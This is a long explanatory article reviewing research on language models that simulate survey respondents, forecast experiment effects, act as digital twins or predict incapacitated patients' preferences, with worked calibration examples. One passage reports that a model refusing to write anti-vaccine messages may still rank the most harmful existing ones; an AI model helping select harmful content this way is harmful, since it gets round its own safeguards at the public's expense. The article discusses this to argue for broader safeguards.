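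Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome, which makes different outcomes comparable. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.15 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.19 for the average of the other papers and 0.20 for predicting no effect every time. Part of each forecast error comes from sampling error in the trial itself. Where Vivalt had the figures to remove sampling error, the RMSE was about 0.12 for the model and 0.20 for predicting no effect. So the model's forecasts contain a lot of information, but they don't capture a large part of what determines an effect.

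The exaggeration had nearly disappeared. The slope of real effects on predicted ones was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models. With a slope of 0.86, leaflet B in the council's example would gain 6.9 points and be worth printing. Newer models may be one reason for the improvement, but Vivalt also changed the method by asking for the effect directly, without personas.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 classic social experiments on which models both predict an effect's direction directly and simulate the participants. It argues that errors can build up across the stages of a simulation, so a model whose direct prediction is right can still produce a wrong effect when it simulates people. Someone who only needs to know the effect of a leaflet should at least try asking the model directly before paying to simulate a thousand personas.

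Vivalt's plans describe the intervention, the people and the outcome in unusual detail, and such plans often state how large an effect the researchers designed the trial to detect. Dropping papers whose plans reported pilot results made little difference. A council with a draft leaflet has no such plan, but it could write one, and this might help because the models tended to do better on longer plans. Selection may also have inflated the models' scores. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans had a reported result that matched closely enough to score, and those may be the easier ones.

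### Other countries and actual behaviour

All 70 experiments in the main archive were American. Anthis, who led the review of 53 simulation studies, warns in a 2025 article from Stanford that models don't generalise well to new settings. Li and Ji's data from 62 countries show how large the errors can get.

Three AI models' estimates of the effects of 11 climate messages were off by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Two regressions fitted to human answers were off by a little over 4. Even a perfect forecast would have shown some error, because each country had only about 80 people in each arm. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone shifts the measured effect by about 3 points on average in groups of that size. The regressions may therefore have been close to the best possible score, and the AI models were far from it.

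Li and Ji found no consistent pattern of smaller errors in rich, English-speaking countries and larger errors elsewhere. A user in a new country therefore needs an experiment from that country to check the model's estimates against.

The largest errors were in simulating what people did. Besides answering questions about their beliefs and support for policies, participants could work on a task to have up to eight trees planted. The simulated people acted on their opinions far more consistently than the real ones. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt made the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour.

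Li and Ji then rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on beliefs mostly fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on tree planting moved in no consistent direction. Showing the model real answers from six similar people didn't help. For Claude 3 Haiku, it raised the error in the predicted tree-planting effect from 8 points to 44, which is equivalent to three and a half trees out of eight.

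The climate study used small, inexpensive models, and two of the three were already old when it appeared in 2026. The newest models predicted effects well in Vivalt's trials, which include behaviour such as purchases. The two studies differ in the models, the method, the subject and the amount of description, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. Running Vivalt's procedure on the climate experiment would cost little and help to find out, although the experiment's results are now public and may be in the training text of newer models.

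### Pictures, experiences and conversations

Simulations work best when the model can be given the same material as the participants. A prompt can include a text message in full, but a video has to be described in words, which leaves out the music and the speaker's face. The main archive therefore offers little evidence about how well GPT-4 would rank television advertisements.

Some writing tasks have the same problem, because their effect comes from what people write. One of the climate interventions asked participants to write a letter from their future selves. Participants could draw on their own lives, but the model had only the instructions. Li and Ji found that the effects of exercises like this were harder to estimate than those of messages about what other people do.

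Such effects can still be predictable. Most of the treatments in Vivalt's trials were not texts, and one of the studies was about banning phones in schools. A forecaster can predict the effect of a phone ban without experiencing one, if someone describes the ban well and similar policies have a track record. So for a video or a new bus route, asking a model directly for the effect seems more promising than having it simulate the people affected.

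Conversation adds another difficulty, because each person's answer depends on what the others say. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested personas on both individual and group experiments. For individuals, adding answers from a quarter of the participants halved the typical error of the raw predictions, from 0.224 to 0.112. The results for effects on groups followed the same pattern, with more uncertainty when the groups had an advisory role. A council that wants to predict how a citizens' assembly would react to a new argument will probably need data from some real discussions.

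### Messages that backfire

Messages sometimes backfire. This is the result a campaign most needs to know about in advance, but the tests provide the least evidence on whether models can predict it. In Vivalt's data, few trials found harmful effects, and the models rarely predicted them.

Suppose a campaign has 200 messages and 10 of them would backfire. A model that predicts success for all 200 gets the direction right 95% of the time. A more useful model might flag 6 of the 10, along with 19 of the 190 harmless messages, and miss the other 4 that would backfire. Its predictions may be good enough for deciding which messages to test on people first, but not for skipping the test.

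A proper evaluation would collect messages known to have backfired and report how many of those backfires the model predicts and how many false alarms it raises. It should also include messages that seem obviously persuasive but failed. A model that predicts that every well-written argument works would do badly on this test, even though it would do well on most archives.

### Uses and misuse

Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. The team then used its archives to test three applications: piloting a study, choosing between interventions and finding published effects that need replication. In the last case, a published effect far from the prediction would be a candidate for replication.

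The exaggerated effect sizes are a serious problem for piloting, because an experiment needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gain from a baseline near 50%, a council needs about 270 people in each arm. If leaflet A's real gain is 6 points, the council needs about 1,090 in each arm. With only 270, it would miss the effect about 70% of the time and might discard a leaflet that works. Anyone planning a sample from simulated effects should rescale them first.

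People with bad intentions can also use a model's ability to rank messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone choose the most harmful existing ones. He suggests that safeguards should cover ranking and targeting as well as writing. That will be hard to do well, because a health agency deciding which false claims to answer first would make almost the same request.

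## What tests on particular people show

A model's errors about individual people can cancel out when it estimates the average effect of a leaflet, but not when a shopping agent is buying a coat for one person or a doctor is deciding how to treat one unconscious patient.

The usual remedy is to give the model far more information about the person, which turns a persona into a digital twin. Two large studies measured how much this helps. Their results agree more than the headlines suggest, although one study seems encouraging at first and the other dismal.

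### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues collected unusually detailed information on their 1,052 participants. An AI interviewer asked each of them aloud about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics, and chose follow-up questions based on the answers. The average transcript was about 6,500 words long. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in one arm of each of five experiments. The retest covered everything except the interview.

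The first version of the study, posted in 2024, became known for a score of 85%, which was a share of the noise ceiling rather than the share of answers the twins matched. In the 2026 revision, the interview twins reach 83% of the ceiling with the original model, GPT-4o, and 88% with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

Short self-descriptions written by the participants did no better than demographic personas. Giving the model either the interview or the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about nine points. When the team removed a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the interviews, participants stated the answer outright for about one survey question in ten, and said something the model could infer it from for about four in ten. The team had already removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with the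 interview.

The extra information didn't help predict choices in the games, where players decided how much money to share with strangers or trust them with. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the best-informed twins, 0.27 for demographic personas, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds. Sharing money with strangers is not much like shopping, but the games were the only part of the study where choices cost people money, so the result is a bad sign for an agent that spends its owner's money.

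In the five experiments, the best-informed twins typically overestimated effects by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic personas. Part of the excess arises because Park and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations and simulated answers vary too little. In one extreme case, all 513 demographic personas in one arm chose a particular option and only 1 of 539 in the other arm did, although the real effect was modest.

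The twins ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but the 95% range is wide, from 0.22 to 0.99, because there were so few experiments. They were poor at predicting which groups would respond more strongly. The best-informed twins showed 12 differences between groups, 11 of which did not appear among the real participants, though the human sample may have been too small to reveal some of them.

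Several members of the team now have stakes in companies that sell simulations of people. The interview transcripts aren't public, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and put the same questions to their digital twins. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers preregistered 164 outcomes.

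They scored accuracy by how close each twin came on the answer scale, so a miss of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers. These are the averages for GPT-4.1:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
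| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The personal data added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographics. It raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still low. If half the people and half their twins answer yes to a yes/no question, a correlation of 0.20 means that a twin is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

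Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro or a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers changed the results little. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

The profiles may limit accuracy as much as the models do. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question whose answer it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so 500 answers about someone's personality and reasoning apparently reveal little about whether that person would share a particular news article.

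The twins achieved the same correlation as this statistical model did with about 180 people's answers. Park and colleagues similarly found that a conventional model needed roughly 200 people's answers to each question to match the interview twins. A twin can therefore replace a couple of hundred survey answers for predicting individuals, which is useful when nobody has asked the question yet. It can still be a poor guide to any one person, because predictions based on a couple of hundred other people's answers are also often wrong about individuals.

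### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five ways in which the twins differed from the people they modeled. Park and colleagues later checked their own twins for the same faults.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues' twins | Park and colleagues' best-informed twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64% |
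| Stereotyping | Answers were closer to those of a demographic persona than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the demographic persona 69% |
| Uneven accuracy | Better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | Gaps by education and income were under 3 points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of other people and of technology | Almost no partisan lean, but still somewhat more trusting of other people |
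| Hyper-rationality | Knew facts that people didn't, and made fewer of the usual mistakes | No improvement over demographic personas in the money games |

Hyper-rationality is the distortion that matters most for an agent, because an agent has to predict what its owner would choose, including choices that look unwise. It may also be the hardest to remove. In Park and colleagues' study, even fine-tuning a model on other participants' choices in the same games didn't reduce it, and instead made the model too generous.

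Leakage can hide this fault. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. A developer who tested twins only on textbook experiments would conclude that they share human weaknesses, when they may only be reproducing results from their training data.

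### Why the results look so different

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because two different calculations are both called correlation. Suppose everyone likes trains more than buses and buses more than taxis. A model that gives every resident the same three ratings, in that order, will have a high correlation with each resident's ratings across the three options. But its ratings don't distinguish residents who like buses more from those who like them less, so its correlation across people is zero.

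For personality and the games, Park and colleagues' main figures are correlations across traits or games within each person. Their supplement also gives correlations across people, which is what Peng and colleagues measured. For the interview twins, switching to correlations across people lowers the figure from 0.83 to 0.56 for personality and from 0.48 to 0.11 for the games. Demographic personas scored 0.56 on the games by the first method and only 0.04 by the second, which means they could predict which games draw larger sums but were almost no help in predicting which players are generous.

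On the games, then, the interview twins did worse than the average in the other study, even though they are seen as a success and that study is seen as damning. The two studies differ mainly on the survey questions. The correlation across people between the interview twins and participants was about 0.57 on questions with ordered answers and 0.65 on yes/no questions. Park and colleagues estimated the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

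The type of question probably explains most of the remaining difference. The General Social Survey asks about facts such as marriage and work, and about attitudes that many people have held for years. The interview covers many of the same topics. Interview twins were right on 80% of the questions about facts and behaviour, compared with 67% of those about politics. Peng and colleagues mostly asked participants to react to things they had never seen before, such as a particular job advertisement. Many of those reactions may depend on the details of the advertisement or on the participant's mood that day, and no profile contains either.

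How much people's answers vary also matters, because twins can score high accuracy on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way even if their answers don't correlate with people's real answers. The choice of model matters less. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised Park and colleagues' accuracy on the survey by about four points but didn't consistently improve results on the games.

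Someone planning to use a twin should therefore ask how closely the new question relates to the information the twin was given about the person. Two hours of conversation about someone's life are a reasonable basis for predicting their view on abortion, but a much weaker one for predicting which of two sofas they would buy. A record of their past furniture purchases would probably help more with that.

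### Choosing a measure for the decision

An agent that acts for one person must be accurate about the kind of choice it will make, and how accurate depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose answering a question takes 50p worth of the owner's time and a wrong purchase costs £5 to put right. The agent should then buy without asking only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The best-informed twins were wrong on 27% of survey answers, and an agent that was wrong that often about purchases should nearly always ask.

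Correlation across people is the right measure for choosing among people. If a council wants the 100 residents out of 1,000 who are most interested in joining a citizens' assembly, it doesn't matter whether the twins exaggerate everyone's interest. With a correlation of 0.20 and normally distributed interest, the chosen 100 would be about 0.35 standard deviations more interested than the average resident, compared with 1.75 if the council knew everyone's interest exactly. The twins' gain is small but may be worth having if they already exist.

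Peng and colleagues give an example of how twins can rank people better without being more accurate. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

Consistency can't replace either measure. When Park and colleagues ran their interview twins twice, the twins gave the same survey answer 96% of the time. People repeat their own answers far less often, but many of the twins' repeated answers were wrong.

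### Learning from a person's past choices

A record of someone's earlier decisions seems a more direct guide than an interview. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 trained annotators, whose job is to compare pairs of chatbot replies and say which is better. Each annotator made 100 judgements on a task and could choose "neutral". Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud.

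The researchers showed language models up to eight of a person's earlier judgements and asked them to predict new ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model that knew nothing about the person. That was the best result among many combinations of model and data, so a similar system will probably gain less. People's spoken explanations helped most. Records of what people clicked on and how long they looked at it are much cheaper to collect, but they often made the predictions worse. A company that wants to learn its customers' preferences may do better by occasionally asking them why they chose something than by silently logging their behaviour.

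Some people were much harder to predict, mainly those who often chose "neutral" and those who tended to disagree with the majority. But people with unusual preferences have the most to gain from a personal model, since a model of the average person already serves everybody else fairly well. The tendency to choose "neutral" carried over from one task to another, so a developer might be able to identify some of these hard-to-predict people early and have the agent ask them more often.

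### Better predictions of people, worse totals

A twin that predicts individuals more accurately may not give better estimates for the whole population. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a Chinese company's stock collapse. Adding facts about each person generally made the individual predictions more accurate, with diminishing returns, but it did not reliably improve the overall distribution of answers and sometimes made it worse.

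A model can get better at predicting individuals while its estimate of the group gets worse. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a levy, and a model wrongly classifies 20 supporters as opponents and 20 opponents as supporters. It is right about only 60 people, but its total of 60 supporters is correct. Better profiles of the residents then lead it to classify all the opponents correctly, but it still misclassifies the same 20 supporters. The model is now right about 80 people, but it estimates support at 40% instead of the true 60%.

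Richer information can also make average answers more accurate. In Park and colleagues' study, it roughly halved the error in the averages with Claude Opus 5.5 and reduced it by 30% with GPT-4o. But a council that commissions twins to estimate a total still has to check the total, because accurate predictions of individuals don't guarantee an accurate total.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few facts about a person hold much of the predictive information. The most informative fifth of the attributes held about half of it, measured one attribute at a time. Half of the attributes, selected for informativeness, captured around 80% or more, while a random half captured about 45%. Finding out which facts matter requires human answers to the question, or at least to a similar one. Still, asking ten relevant questions may be a better choice than a two-hour interview when the twin is needed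 for only one purpose.

### Patients who cannot speak

Most people never write an advance directive, a document that records which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Existing directives often fail to cover the situation the patient ends up in, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out. A relative or friend, known as a surrogate, then usually has to make a substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

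Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes their plan. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given characteristics would most likely want. Rid and Wendler expected the predictor to be at least as accurate as surrogates.

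Overall accuracy can make this comparison misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A predictor that always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time, slightly better than surrogates who are right two thirds of the time. But it is wrong about all 30 patients who want the treatment. If the surrogates are equally accurate for both groups, they will be right about roughly 20 of those 30. A hospital should therefore ask for a predictor's accuracy separately for patients who would want the treatment and those who would refuse it, especially when a mistake is fatal.

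The example also helps explain critics' objection from autonomy, that a prediction based on people of the same age, sex and religion fails to respect the patient as an individual, even when it is right, because it doesn't draw on the patient's own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's digital footprint, such as emails and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that substituted judgement respects the autonomy the patient used to have by tying the decision to the values the patient held then. A surrogate's guess isn't the patient's own choice either, so if a personalised model reflected those values more accurately, it would arguably respect the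 patient more.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the patient's writing contains relevant evidence, people can read it themselves, with more context than a personalised predictor would preserve. If it doesn't, Marchegiani argues, the predictor will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want, so the original objection still applies.

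Evidence can be relevant without stating the answer, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. In Park and colleagues' interviews, the model had to infer the answer about four times as often as the participant had stated it. Even when a patient's emails do state the answer, a family in an intensive care unit is unlikely to read twenty years of them to find it. But Marchegiani is right that a confident paragraph in the patient's style looks the same whether it is based on the patient's own words or on demographics, and Peng and colleagues' twins relied heavily on demographics even with 500 answers available. A tool that showed the surrogate the passages behind its prediction, and indicated when there were none, would address much of this objection.

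Surrogates seem open to using preference predictors, within limits. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using them. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that the surrogate should make the decision whatever the patient's preferences were, which conflicts with the standard predictors are meant to serve, that surrogates should choose as the patient would have. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

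Testing is harder here than for surveys because a patient who can't speak can't confirm the prediction. Researchers can instead question healthy people, or patients who can still communicate, about hypothetical treatments and compare how well the predictor and the surrogate predict each person's answers. They should repeat the questions later, since some people will change their minds. Even then, people's answers about a hypothetical ventilator may differ from what they would want once they needed one.

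### Agents that people help to build

Letting people correct their own twin is an obvious safeguard if they can still speak. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, who each helped build an agent to represent them in decisions about home energy. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a description. In an interview, the person corrected the description, tried out the agent and refined it. Afterwards, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new situations, such as when to charge an electric car.

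Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some thought their agent expressed their preferences better than they could. But when people's and agents' separate answers were compared, agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because taking part can increase trust while hiding the agents' errors.

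One plausible reason is that participants were mostly checking a description of themselves. Someone can agree that they care about comfort and dislike waste and still choose differently from the agent when the two conflict. Errors about home energy are also hard to notice, because many people have no settled preference about tariffs or charging times. If the agent offers them a clear and sensible answer, they may adopt it, and the agent will then appear to have predicted a preference it helped create.

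Because agents are similar, they could cause problems that no single owner would see. If agents in thousands of households rate much the same time as sensible for charging a car, the cars may all start charging at once.

Fell had only twelve participants, too few to measure how common overtrust is, and no comparison group that received ready-made agents. People might have trusted ready-made agents just as much. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to build an agent or receive one, then compare trust and accuracy. Meanwhile, owners can check an agent by writing down their own answers to a dozen new questions before looking at the agent's. Most of Fell's participants wanted an agent that would only advise them at first and act only with their permission, and some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust. On this evidence, an agent should earn that freedom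 through its record on such questions, because an owner's feeling of being understood is a poor guide to the agent's accuracy.

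## Attaching an honest uncertainty to the estimate

A shopping agent should ask its owner first when its chance of being wrong is too high, and a council should avoid holding a ballot when its chance of losing is too high. Both rules work only if the stated chance is about right. Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and intervals are calibrated if 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

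A single estimate can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a model gives a levy a 70% chance of passing and voters reject it, the 70% may still have been right. Checking calibration takes many estimates with known outcomes.

### Checking stated probabilities

A reliability table groups past forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the event happened in each group. Suppose a model gives the chance that a majority of residents supports each of 100 proposals, and the council then surveys residents about all of them. These results are invented:

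| Stated chance of a majority | Proposals | Had a majority | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The model is overconfident, but only the bottom row is good evidence of it. If the true rate were 90%, the result for 50 proposals would rarely fall below about 82% by chance. In the middle row, 18 out of 30 is an ordinary result for a true rate of 70%.

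The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, measures what the overconfidence costs. When a model states probability p for a group of events and a share f of them happen, the group's score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is small when f is close to 0 or 1, meaning the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. All three rows in the table score 0.25, the same as stating 50% for everything. Replacing each stated probability with the actual rate lowers the overall score to 0.227. But stating the overall rate of 64% for every proposal would score 0.230 and also be perfectly calibrated. The overconfidence is easy to correct, but the corrected forecasts hardly distinguish popular proposals from unpopular ones.

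### Checking intervals

For intervals, the measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Measuring coverage also takes many questions. If 95% intervals contain the true value on 17 of 20 questions, that is weak evidence against them, because intervals with true 95% coverage do that badly or worse about one time in 13. If they contain it on 170 of 200, they are almost certainly too narrow.

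*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) illustrates the scale of a serious test. It draws 400 questions from data on personality, health and jobs, and leaves out groups with too few people. Small groups make the human benchmark noisy, which makes good intervals look bad. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, an honest 95% interval is about ±12 points, but that interval would contain the result of a 100-person survey only about 87% of the time.

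The tester should also report how wide the intervals are, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value. Asking the model for its own interval is risky. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) finds that the intervals models state are too narrow and proposes widening them according to the model's errors on other questions.

### Why more simulated respondents make the interval worse

Survey software calculates a margin of error from the number of responses, even when the responses are simulated. In the night-bus example, the model estimates 56% support. Suppose its errors are unbiased and normally distributed, with an RMSE of 6 points no matter how many responses it generates.

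| Simulated residents | Calculated 95% margin | How often the interval contains true support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±31 points | 93% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 79% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 38% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 13% |

The calculated margin covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of responses grows. The model's own error is still about 6 points after 10,000 responses, so a council that paid for the largest simulation would get the most misleading interval.

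Real tests show the same limit. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people barely reduced the error of Verasight's synthetic poll, and Wang and colleagues found that their population estimates levelled off with 50 to 100 simulated people.

### An interval from past errors

The simplest honest interval comes from the model's record on similar questions. With an RMSE of 6 points, the 95% interval is ±1.96 × 6, or about ±12 points, which puts support for the levy between 44% and 68%. If the RMSE comes from only ten questions, the interval should be about ±13 points, because the RMSE is also uncertain.

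Conformal prediction doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. The council lists the sizes of the model's errors on n past questions, from smallest to largest. The 95% interval is the new estimate plus or minus the error in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. That is the second-largest error with 39 past questions and the largest with 19. With ten, even the largest error guarantees only 91% coverage. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) sets out this procedure for simulated polls about data centres, but the researchers couldn't afford to carry it out.

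The guarantee assumes that the new question resembles a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. It also holds only on average, so the intervals might contain the truth on 99% of national questions and 80% of local ones. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes this point about subgroups, using conventional statistical models. One remedy it tests is calibrating each group separately, which requires past errors for every group.

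### How many people a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, keep the ordinary survey formula but limit how many simulated responses go into it. Their basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect past questions that resemble the new one and have human answers.
2. Generate many simulated answers to each.
3. For each question, calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers, widened by a fixed factor C. The interval is the average ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k), where s is the standard deviation of the answers.
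4. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
5. Find the largest k at which this happens on no more than 2.5% of questions, with every smaller k also passing. Use that many simulated answers for the new question.

The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages are noisy too. When an interval misses the true value, the human average has about an even chance of being further from the interval than the true value is, which always counts as a miss. If it falls on the other side of the true value, it may land inside the interval, and then the miss isn't counted. The observed misses could therefore be as few as half of the real ones.

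The factor C is necessary because the ordinary margin accounts only for random variation in the simulated answers. As the table above shows, even ten responses give slightly less than 95% coverage without it. If the council knew the size of its model's errors exactly, a factor of 10 would allow about 625 simulated answers and give an interval of ±12 points, the same margin as a poll of 62 real people.

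Dividing k by C therefore gives roughly the number of real people the model is equivalent to. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a hidden pool of people, one of whom answers each time someone asks a question. Asking a million times would reveal the pool's opinion exactly, but the pool would still contain only 62 people.

Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to estimate how many pupils would answer correctly. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On the mathematics questions, no model matched much more than 20 people. When tested on questions held back from the calibration, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, or more often. The coverage Huang and colleagues can prove is lower, only about 86% for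 a 95% interval calibrated on the 231 opinion questions they used.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition. A model is worth r people if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. For a share p, r is p(1 − p) divided by the model's squared RMSE, so the council's model is worth about 0.25 / 0.06², or 69 people.

That makes the invented RMSE of 6 look optimistic. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models. The models' estimates were about as accurate as surveying 6 to 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 people on 250 poll questions asked after the models' training. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, and the last column below converts its equivalent sample size into a 95% margin of error for a share near one half.

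| Questions | Claude Fable 5.2's worth in people | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Social Survey | 345 | ±5 points |
| New American polls | 54 | ±13 points |
| All older surveys | 23 | ±20 points |
| Afrobarometer (African countries) | 17 | ±24 points |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 13 | ±27 points |

The first row probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the General Social Survey is so widely cited that the model may have memorised some of the results.

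Intervals calculated as though Claude Fable 5.2's estimates came from 23 people contained 96% of the published shares in the older surveys. This is encouraging, but the figure of 23 came from the same questions. The model did better than 22 people typically would on three quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. A single interval width is therefore too wide for most questions and much too narrow for a few.

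The two definitions of how many people a model is worth aren't interchangeable. A 95% interval has to allow for unusually large errors, while the definition by Bang and colleagues uses the average squared error. When Bang and colleagues applied a formula from Huang and colleagues to their own sixteen models, it typically gave a little over half as many people as their own definition did.

### Three ways to get the percentages

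If a model estimates that 56% of residents support the levy and 44% oppose it, those figures describe disagreement among residents, but they don't show how far the 56% may be from the true figure. More accurate estimates justify a narrower uncertainty interval, and their accuracy depends partly on how the model is asked.

Repeated sampling means prompting a model for one answer at a time and counting the results, but models tend to repeat the same answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that prompting repeatedly for a single travel destination produced almost no variety. Prompting the same model once for a whole distribution produced about 35 destinations, with probabilities as spread out as those of 16 to 19 equally popular places. The wider spread isn't necessarily accurate, but real travellers certainly don't all go to the same place.

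Another method reads the probability the model gives to the first token of each possible answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, so "Don" can stand for Donald Trump. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "donald" and "Tru". It points out that many providers reveal only the most likely tokens, so some answers may get no probability.

Token probabilities are also usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Bang and colleagues found that the raw token probabilities of three small models estimated opinion only as well as asking between 1.3 and 3.9 people would. Giving every option an equal share did as well as asking 4.4 people. Flattening the probabilities and correcting for too few "don't know" answers raised the models' figures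 to between 6 and 7 people.

The third method is to ask the model what percentage of the population would choose each option. For most current chatbots, this is the best place to start. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that stated percentages consistently beat token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. It used token probabilities for base models, which haven't had that training. The training improved estimates on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided.

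*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared asking models for percentages with sampling their answers repeatedly, across nine tasks. Most general-purpose models did better when asked for percentages, while models trained specially on human behaviour tended to do better with repeated sampling. Centaur, for example, ranked second when sampled repeatedly and last when asked for percentages.

Simulating individuals didn't consistently help in Bang and colleagues' tests either. A panel of sixteen personas lowered Claude Fable 5.2's worth from 23.2 people to 22.0, and GPT-6.1-sol's from 20.3 to 16.0. Personas are still useful for learning which answers people tend to give together, since separate percentages for each question can't show that.

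### Rewording the prompt and reordering the options

The strongest models now give fairly stable percentages, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Bang and colleagues asked four models all 961 questions again with a reworded prompt. The errors with the two wordings had a correlation of 0.94 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.82 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. If both wordings have an RMSE of 6 points, a correlation of 0.94 means their estimates typically differ by 6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.94)), or about 2 points. A council that tried both might see estimates of 55% and 57% and conclude that it knew the answer to within a point or two, when each estimate is typically off by about 6.

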